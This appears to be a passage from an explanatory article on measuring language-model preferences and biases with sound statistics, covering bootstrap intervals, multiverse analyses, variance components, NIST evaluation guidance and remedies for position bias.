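The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can take this into account. The researcher picks 50 pairs at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all 40 draws for each chosen pair together. The researcher then recalculates the four percentages and the average log-odds. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares five ways of resampling and recommends this one, which runs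 each input several times and then resamples the inputs.

A comparison of models or conditions should use the same resampled items for each. *MisleadQA* (2026) does this to keep the comparisons paired, so an item that is unusual for every model doesn't add to the uncertainty about the difference between them.

Items that share material also need to be resampled together. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) resamples 29 base tasks, each with all its variants. If the 50 pairs in the example used only five word lists, the researcher would have to resample the lists. Ignoring such groups can make a score look much more precise than it is, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns. But with so few groups, the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) considers this problem common because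 many test sets come from only two to ten sources. The standard formulas are also unreliable below a few hundred items, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). In the example, adding more word lists would help more than using a better formula.

### Looking across many setups

A check with several wordings, layouts and label sets soon produces dozens of results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to handle a similar problem in psychology, where researchers often have several reasonable ways to exclude, transform or code their data but report only one. In a multiverse analysis, they analyze the data under every reasonable combination of these choices and report all the results. The paper uses a study of fertility, religiosity and political attitudes to show that relying on a single choice of data set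 can mislead.

Tests of language models can treat each setup as one branch of the multiverse. Suppose the researcher in the example uses two label sets, three wordings and two layouts, giving 12 combinations, and averages the log-odds over both orders within each. The 12 results might range from 0.2 to 1.3, equivalent to a 55% to 79% probability of choosing metaphors. A specification curve would plot them in order of size, with marks underneath showing the labels, wording and layout used for each. If all the low results came from one wording, the marks would show this.

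The check averages over the two orders within each combination because they are halves of one measurement. If each order counted as a separate branch, about half the branches would favour sorting, and the preference would seem to have failed the check.

A model's score can vary greatly with the test setup. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 setups, all of a kind that published evaluations use. Gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89% depending on the setup, and each of four models came first in at least one setup. Scoring method affected the results more than option order or prompt format did.

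A range is easy to understand, but it tends to widen as researchers add setups, and it includes chance variation. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test in which gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on 198 science questions across different prompts and temperatures. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same setup varied by about as much.

### Dividing the variation into components

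Variance components show how much of the variation comes from the items, the setups and the repeats. Messing estimates them with a statistical model and uses them to predict how precise a new design would be. For the example, a simplified version of the formula is:

variance of the average = V_item / N + V_wording / W + V_both / (N × W) + V_draw / D

N is the number of task pairs, W the number of wordings and D the total number of draws. V_item measures how much the preference differs between pairs, and V_wording how much it differs between wordings. V_both measures how much the effect of wording differs from pair to pair, and V_draw is the random variation in single answers.

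Suppose a small pilot study gives values of 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 and 7 on the log-odds scale. The table shows how uncertain the 0.76 estimate is under different assumptions, using 50 pairs and 2,000 draws in each case.

| Variation included | Wordings tested | Standard error | 95% interval for the share choosing metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws only | 1 | 0.06 | 66% to 71% |
| Draws and items | 1 | 0.15 | 61% to 74% |
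| Draws, items and wordings | 1 | 0.35 | 52% to 81% |
| Draws, items and wordings | 10 | 0.17 | 60% to 75% |

The first interval is appropriate only for a claim about these 50 pairs under this one wording. For a claim about other pairs and wordings, using ten times as many draws with the same wording would lower the standard error only from 0.351 to 0.347. Spreading the original 2,000 draws over ten wordings would halve the standard error.

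Messing found the same problem in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two model replies is better. He used three models as judges in place of the voters, with five versions of the prompt, and took the average across all judges and prompts as the target. With 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target only 78% of the time. Coverage was better with 100 comparisons, because more data narrowed the interval around the result of one particular setup.

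The largest source of uncertainty varies between tests. For MMLU exam questions, most of the uncertainty came from the choice of questions, and prompt wording contributed less than 3%. In a test of whether replies were safe, differences between judges accounted for 44%. Adding a second judge may therefore help more than adding another wording in a preference study that uses a model to interpret free-form replies.

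Components also help with interpreting an average. The model in the example might choose metaphors 68% of the time on every pair, or always choose them on 68% of the pairs and never on the rest. NIST found a similar contrast between two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question about tables than on each question about logical fallacies, but their results varied more between the table questions.

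### Fixing the decision rule in advance

A researcher who sees the results first can usually find a reason to prefer one summary over another. The rule for the example might be:

- Report a preference for metaphors if the whole 95% interval, allowing for items and wordings, is above 55%.
- Report no meaningful preference if an equivalence test places the share between 45% and 55%.
- Otherwise, report that the test did not settle the matter.

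With one wording, the interval of 52% to 81% does not settle whether the model has a preference. Using ten wordings, assuming the same average, narrows the interval to 60% to 75%, which supports a preference. The researcher should also write down the setups, the number of draws, how non-answers are treated and the main comparisons. Paruchuri and colleagues, for example, fixed the orders for every item before their audit and used the same orders for all 18 models.

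*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) recommends reporting a prediction interval for new datasets as well as an equivalence test, and the same can be done for new wordings. Even if the average over ten wordings is well established, a single new wording may give a different result. In the example, a new wording would probably produce a share between 51% and 81%. A developer who plans to use one fixed prompt needs this wider range.

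### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary and mainly concern what models can do.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft discusses sensitivity to prompts, warns that the statistical analysis may not account for differences in prompt format, and recommends qualifying claims accordingly. The draft treats the number of trials per item mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas the Princeton researchers would require repeated runs and systematic changes to the prompt. They ran each task five times in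 their own tests of 14 models. They also found that errors in a benchmark's answer key distorted measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, built on the draft in July 2026. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define precisely, in advance, what they are measuring, to explain why the chosen tasks measure it, and to document every change they make to the procedure. It also recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a preference test measures, but researchers can still apply most of its advice to such tests.

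The advice on validity is the most useful for preference studies, because a result can hold under every change of setup and still be misinterpreted. Suppose the metaphor tasks in the example always need shorter replies than the sorting tasks. The model might choose the metaphor tasks under every order, label and wording because it prefers short replies. Testing more wordings wouldn't reveal this, but testing new tasks matched for reply length would.

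### Can enough variations make any preference vanish?

The main objection to robustness checks is that a determined critic can always find a setup in which a preference disappears. The objection holds if a check requires the preference to appear in every setup. If a real preference has a 95% chance of appearing in each setup, independently of the others, its chance of appearing in all of 26 setups is 0.95^26, or about 26%, so whether it passes depends mostly on how many setups the critic tried.

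Parupudi's results show the effect of requiring unanimity. No model answered more than 21.5% of the questions correctly under all 26 setups, although the best scored 88% under the standard one. Neighbouring models in the ranking tied or almost tied on the questions that each got consistently right or consistently wrong. Parupudi rightly doesn't conclude that the models are equally capable, because questions that pass such a strict filter are probably very easy or very hard for both, and we would expect few differences on them.

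One badly chosen variation can also dominate the result. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they gave an answer. He excluded that wording because it broke his rule that the answer format stay the same. Including it and marking those replies wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from less than 3% to 70%.

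Some changes of meaning are easy to overlook. "Pick the more useful task" sounds much like "Pick one task", but it adds a criterion, and a model that prefers metaphors might sensibly answer that sorting is more useful. Researchers could bias the check by adding several such wordings to discredit the preference, or by leaving out every wording that weakened it in a pilot. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* acknowledges that researchers can selectively add or omit branches, and proposes asking many people to suggest them. For a model test, independent researchers could write the wordings from the stated claim without seeing any results, and others could check that the meaning is the same.

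The choice of summary also affects how strict the check is. Reporting the worst result makes the check stricter as setups are added, so it is suitable only when a single failure would matter, as in some safety tests. An average with an interval doesn't have this effect, and neither does the share of setups that favour one option.

Putting two control comparisons through the same variations also helps. One should have an obvious answer, such as a choice between writing a poem and helping someone build a weapon. If the variations make that preference disappear too, they are too severe or the scoring is faulty. The other should offer two identical tasks. If a preference between them survives the variations, the check is too lenient.

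### Why removing a bias is harder than measuring it

Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels the position term in the example, even if nobody knows what causes it. Removing the bias itself means changing how the model responds to each prompt without changing its preference, and attempts to do this often change both.

Lee and colleagues tried four remedies for the gap G between following images and following text. In a system prompt, they asked the model to consider both sources together. They also fine-tuned a model, first on examples with the desired answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Finally, they tried steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. In the table, "before → after" gives each gap on ConflictQA without and with the remedy. The last two columns show the gaps split into source and position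 terms using the log-odds method described earlier.

| Remedy | Model | G, image first | G, image last | Source term (positive = image) | Position term (positive = last source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for balance | GPT-5.4 | 1.80 → 71.26 | 63.37 → 80.49 | 0.77 → 2.00 | 0.73 → 0.22 |
| Request for balance | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.97 → −17.54 | 73.82 → 45.69 | 0.10 → 0.32 | 1.79 → 0.67 |
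| Fine-tuning on examples | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.97 → −67.07 | 73.82 → 52.04 | 0.10 → −0.24 | 1.79 → 1.39 |
| DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.89 → −88.08 | 68.47 → 65.57 | −0.01 → −0.59 | 1.68 → 2.16 |
| Steering, strongest setting | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −38.64 → −86.96 | 77.77 → 60.00 | 0.63 → −0.64 | 1.45 → 2.02 |

Asking GPT-5.4 for balance made it favour images much more, but also reduced the effect of order by about 70%. The prompt therefore helped if the aim is for the model to follow the same source whichever comes last, but made things worse if the aim is equal weight for text and images. A test that always put the image first would have shown only the jump from 1.80 to 71.26, and not the reduced effect of order.

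Lee and colleagues consider fine-tuning on examples the most effective remedy because it moved every gap they measured closer to zero. It also made Qwen2.5-VL-7B follow misleading images less often without reducing its use of reliable ones. But most of the order effect remained, and the request for balance reduced both of the model's two-source gaps more than fine-tuning did. The training examples taught the model to resist misleading images, which probably explains why they did little for the cases where it favoured text. DPO and steering pushed the model towards text in both orders and increased the position term.

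Telling models to avoid bias can also increase it when they judge other models' work. Padolsey reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that models choosing between two responses picked the second about 61% of the time. With the labels (A) and (B), telling the models to avoid position bias raised the share for the second response by more than five percentage points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels. Paruchuri and colleagues found that prompt changes that reduced order effects for Gemini models on text did not carry over to questions about images. A developer therefore has to test a remedy on the same model, labels and type of input that the product will use.

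Software that makes the choice can query the model twice, once in each order, and accept an answer only if both responses agree. The model is still biased, but its bias alone no longer determines the outcome. In the invented example, ignoring differences between task pairs, the two responses would agree only about 41% of the time, and 82% of those agreements would be for metaphors. The software would need another way to decide the remaining 59% of cases.
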